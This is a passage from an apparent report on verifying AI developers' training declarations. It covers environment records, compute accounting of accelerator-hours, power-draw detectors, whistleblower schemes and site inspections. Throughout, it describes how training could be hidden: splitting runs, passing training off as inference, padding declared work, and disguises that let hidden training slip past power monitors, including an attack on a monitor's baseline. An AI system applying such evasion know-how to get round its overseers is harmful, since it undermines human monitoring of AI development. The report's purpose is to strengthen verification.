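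The Avalon run suggests how much a review of the contents might miss. Zarov and colleagues audited their environments before training began, but they found most of the faults they describe by examining the model's attempts during the run. They repeated the audit every one to three days, covering 10,000 to 100,000 sessions each time. They had complete access and wanted to find the faults, and their suppliers had not deliberately hidden any. An outside inspector with a few weeks and an uncooperative developer would presumably find fewer.

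### Behaviour from outside the hashed files

A developer could have the environment fetch part of its behaviour from another machine during the run instead of hiding a rule inside `hotel-booking`. The digests would be correct and the files would contain nothing objectionable, because they would not include the fetched behaviour.

The surest check is to run the environment without network access and see whether it still works, but many environments from honest developers would fail. The Avalon team disabled network access where it could, but some of its tasks needed to download packages or trained models. For those, it used rules on a machine outside the sandbox to control which addresses an environment could reach. An inspector could ask for the same kind of rules and a log of all permitted traffic.

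*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording this traffic for a whole cluster, at the link between the data centre and the outside world. A developer that had to account for every fingerprint would find it hard to deny that `hotel-booking` had received a file at step 300. However, the proposal would not cover undeclared computing resources or data that reached the cluster by another route. The inspector would also have to find the file that changed the reward among an enormous quantity of ordinary traffic.

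### Work split among runs or companies

A developer might list everything and still hide the total by splitting training across several runs. Suppose a regulator allows a model no more than 100,000 attempts at tasks that combine a browser with a payment account. If the developer trains the model in three runs of 40,000 such attempts each, each run's record is within the limit, but the model has made 120,000 attempts in total.

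The `startingCheckpoint` field solves this if no record is missing, because an inspector can follow it back through the earlier records and add up the attempts.

Several companies could divide the work in the same way, with one training on the browser tasks and another on the payment tasks. An inspector with access to both companies' records might find the same checkpoint digest in each, but if the companies are in different countries, there may be no inspector who can see both. The companies may also avoid exchanging a checkpoint, for example by training one company's model on the outputs of the other's.

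Researchers have begun to study a related problem, in which a customer divides one large run among several cloud providers. A paper cited in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) calls this "compute structuring". Each provider usually knows only its own share of the work, so providers would have to pool customer information to detect the practice. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* raises a similar concern about its own scheme, in which small violations in declared and undeclared data centres could add up to a large one.

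### Supervised training on recorded actions

A developer can also record another agent booking hotels and train its own model to imitate the recording. No program scores the model's actions in this kind of supervised training, so a record limited to reinforcement learning would omit this training.

Before any reinforcement learning, Zarov and colleagues trained their model on 38,374 examples, about 600 million tokens, that they had collected from GLM-5.2. They consider this a small number and cite other developers who used 10 million or 22 million. On 16 benchmarks that they kept out of training, the agent teams averaged 46.3% after this stage and 51.8% after the 200 steps of reinforcement learning. Most of the final score was therefore there before they used any of the 147 environments, although these figures do not show how much of the 46.3% came from the examples and how much from the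 original model.

The record for R7 should therefore extend to supervised training and list each dataset with its digest and origin. If an agent produced the examples, the origin should include that agent's checkpoint and the environments it worked in. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that a developer could prove the origin of machine-made data by providing the program that generated it, or by having the data's supplier confirm the sale. An inspector could also have a language model read the examples and look for signs of work in a browser or a payment account.

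This is probably the weakest of the checks for the five kinds of evasion. The supplier may be lying too, and the developer can rewrite the recordings until they read like ordinary instructions. Even an honest developer may not be able to complete the entry. The Avalon team could list GLM-5.2 as the source of its examples, but the environments used to train GLM-5.2 belong to another company.

### Adding up the accelerator-hours

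If the developer leaves out a whole run, an inspector has no record of it to open but can still look for it by checking what the developer's machines were doing. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes how a developer could use this method, called compute accounting, to prove that it had not carried out a particular kind of training. The developer would show that none of its verified jobs contributed to such training and that together those jobs used the full capacity of its data centres.

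Take a developer with 10,000 accelerator chips. Over 30 days, they provide

10,000 × 30 × 24 = 7,200,000 accelerator-hours.

If the declared runs account for 6.5 million of the 7.2 million accelerator-hours, the developer still has to explain the other 0.7 million. That is 9.7% of the total, or about 970 accelerators running all month.

The figure of 6.5 million is itself an estimate. A training record can establish how many calculations a run needed, but accelerators rarely work at their full speed. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* gives a range from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the work and on how well engineers have tuned the software. One of its methods converts calculations into hours like this:

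hours explained = declared calculations ÷ (maximum calculations per hour × assumed utilisation)

Suppose each accelerator can do at most 3.6 × 10<sup>18</sup> calculations per hour and the declared runs needed 9.36 × 10<sup>24</sup>. At 40% utilisation, the runs account for 6.5 million accelerator-hours and leave 0.7 million unexplained. At 50%, they account for only 5.2 million and leave 2 million unexplained. An inspector who assumes 50% will therefore accuse an honest developer that achieved 40%, while one who assumes 40% will miss 1.3 million hours that a developer secretly achieving 50% could use for other work.

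The working paper recommends assuming high utilisation and giving technical help to developers that fall short of it. This approach seems harder to apply to reinforcement learning than to ordinary training. Agents spend much of their time waiting for web pages and test scripts, so utilisation may depend on the environments as much as on the engineers.

Software may also repeat calculations to save memory. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of a developer that declares a run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations but whose chips perform 1.5 × 10<sup>25</sup>. An inspector who measured the chips' activity would find the extra operations even though there was no hidden run. An evasive developer could also exaggerate the work in its declared runs to hide an undeclared one. To detect this, the inspector would have to repeat samples of the declared work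 and check the code for unnecessary calculations.

### Idle time, failed jobs and inference

Most of a gap may have an innocent explanation. None of the proposals for compute accounting discussed here gives a normal figure for idle time or failed jobs, so the division below is invented:

| Developer's explanation for the 0.7 million hours | Accelerator-hours | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Idle time | 300,000 | Power readings close to those of a chip at rest |
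| Failed jobs | 150,000 | Error logs, and the checkpoints saved before each failure |
| Inference | 200,000 | Customer traffic and bills, and a sample of requests to repeat |
| No explanation | 50,000 | |

**Idle time** is the easiest to check because an idle chip draws much less power than a busy one. Accelerators may sit idle while engineers replace parts or while a large job waits for enough of them to become free.

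Failed jobs can use up accelerator-hours quickly. If a run on 5,000 accelerators crashes three hours after its last checkpoint, it loses 15,000 accelerator-hours, so ten such crashes would account for the whole entry. But a job that a developer reports as failed may have saved a usable checkpoint first, so the inspector should ask what it saved and what happened to those files.

Inference, the work of running a finished model, is the most awkward explanation for an inspector to check, because a model in training also runs this way when it makes attempts in an environment. Such attempts used at least 80% of the GPUs in some recent reinforcement-learning runs. A developer could describe that part of a hidden run as serving customers or internal testing, so the inspector would need to see who sent the requests and what the model was asked to do.

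Even after the developer has accounted for 650,000 accelerator-hours, the remaining 50,000 could easily have been enough to train the model on the 50 missing environments. Suppose the model made 1,000 attempts at each environment, averaging 50,000 tokens per attempt, and one accelerator generated 100 tokens per second. Generating the 2.5 billion tokens would take about 6,900 accelerator-hours. If generation was 80% of the work, the whole run would take about 8,700 accelerator-hours, which is less than a fifth of the unexplained hours and about what 12 accelerators provide in a month.

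Compute accounting can therefore reveal large hidden runs. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* covers only work that occupies thousands of chips for several months, and states that smaller jobs could go undetected within the margins of error. A run on 2,000 chips for 60 days would use 2.88 million accelerator-hours, which would be hard to hide in a one-month gap of 0.7 million. A developer that left the same gap every month could hide that many hours in a little over four months, so inspectors should also keep a running total. A small run may still matter, since Anthropic's experiment with 80 exploitable environments produced a markedly worse-behaved model.

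### Power sensors

Inspectors could narrow the gap by measuring what the machines do instead of relying on the developer's logs. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests building meters into the chips to count clock cycles or other signs of activity. External sensors have the advantage that the verifier can own them. Recent experiments have tested whether these sensors can distinguish training from other work.

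Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, attached a current probe to one Nvidia H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of activity. Software learned to recognize the declared work, inference and idle time, and raised an alarm at anything different. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. It also caught all 188 scored episodes in which training alternated with inference, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

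These are strong results from a small test. The model had only 168 million parameters, and Kimpson did not test an operator who adjusts its disguise after learning how the detector works. Earlier detectors did worse on unfamiliar disguises. Kimpson reports that one of them, which used the chips' own activity readings, was 98% accurate overall but detected only 43% of training under one disguise.

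The method also depends on an honest recording of the declared work. When Kimpson mixed a small amount of training into that recording, the monitor missed some hidden training and raised no alarms on declared work, so the verifier would not have known it was failing. This is a serious problem for checking an AI developer, whose declared work includes training. A monitor that accepts the power pattern of `calendar-repair` might well accept the same pattern from an unlisted environment. The test is better suited to a data centre that claims to do no training.

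Measuring a whole building requires fewer sensors. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) looked for the regular rhythm in power use when many chips train together. In simulations, their method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a 1% false alarm rate. Only one of eight disguises worked. Its strongest form hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but the method still caught at least 87% of these runs over a full day. In small-scale tests, training the model equally well with this disguise took 93% to 267% more computing power.

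Those figures are for simulated power, and a run that waits for browsers and test scripts may already have a less regular rhythm. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) calls it an open question how tightly such measurements can bound hidden computation, and derives a formula for the most that a given power reading could hide. An inspector could use such a limit to report that up to a certain number of the 0.7 million hours might have been training, which would be more honest than a plain yes or no.

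### Employees and inspectors

People may know about a run that sensors cannot identify. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* recommends whistleblower programmes partly because they need no new technology and because large AI projects usually involve hundreds of employees. It also lists who might notice each kind of violation. Data-centre staff could know that a cluster was busy when the developer had declared it idle, and engineers could recognise a false description of their work.

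The paper suggests giving employees something definite to check. The developer would send staff on regular visits to an office that the verifier controls. Each visit would last the same time, so the developer could not tell who had reported something. At the office, an employee would use a supervised computer to read the developer's declarations about that employee's work, with the screen turned away from representatives of both sides. The verifier would take away only a hash, to confirm that the employee had seen the same declarations that the developer filed.

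An environment record would suit this procedure well. An engineer who had spent three months building `hotel-booking` would see within a few minutes that it was missing from the record. The engineer could not be sure that the developer had trained on it, but the verifier would know to ask about it next.

Financial rewards might encourage people to come forward. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the fines their information helps produce. To discourage false accusations, a programme could pay only for independently confirmed reports. According to the paper, loyalty and compartmentalisation could still defeat all of this. A run on 12 accelerators might need only two or three people, and they could be the ones who want to hide it.

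Site inspectors would check the physical facts the accounting depends on, beginning with the number of accelerators. If the developer had 10,500 instead of 10,000, the extra 500 would provide 360,000 accelerator-hours a month missing from the calculation. Inspectors could also look for hidden power cables and unmetered generators, and compare the power readings with the capacity of the cooling system. To protect the developer's secrets, inspectors could read the meters on site under the developer's supervision, as nuclear inspectors do with their instruments. The developer could also examine a random sample of the meters for unauthorised functions.

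After a run ends, inspectors may still find saved checkpoints, attempt logs or copies of the environments. The developer would need to explain any checkpoint whose digest appears in no record. These inspections would not cover a data centre that the developer had never declared. Finding one would depend on chip suppliers, power companies, construction workers or intelligence agencies, who may know that the building exists but not what was trained there.
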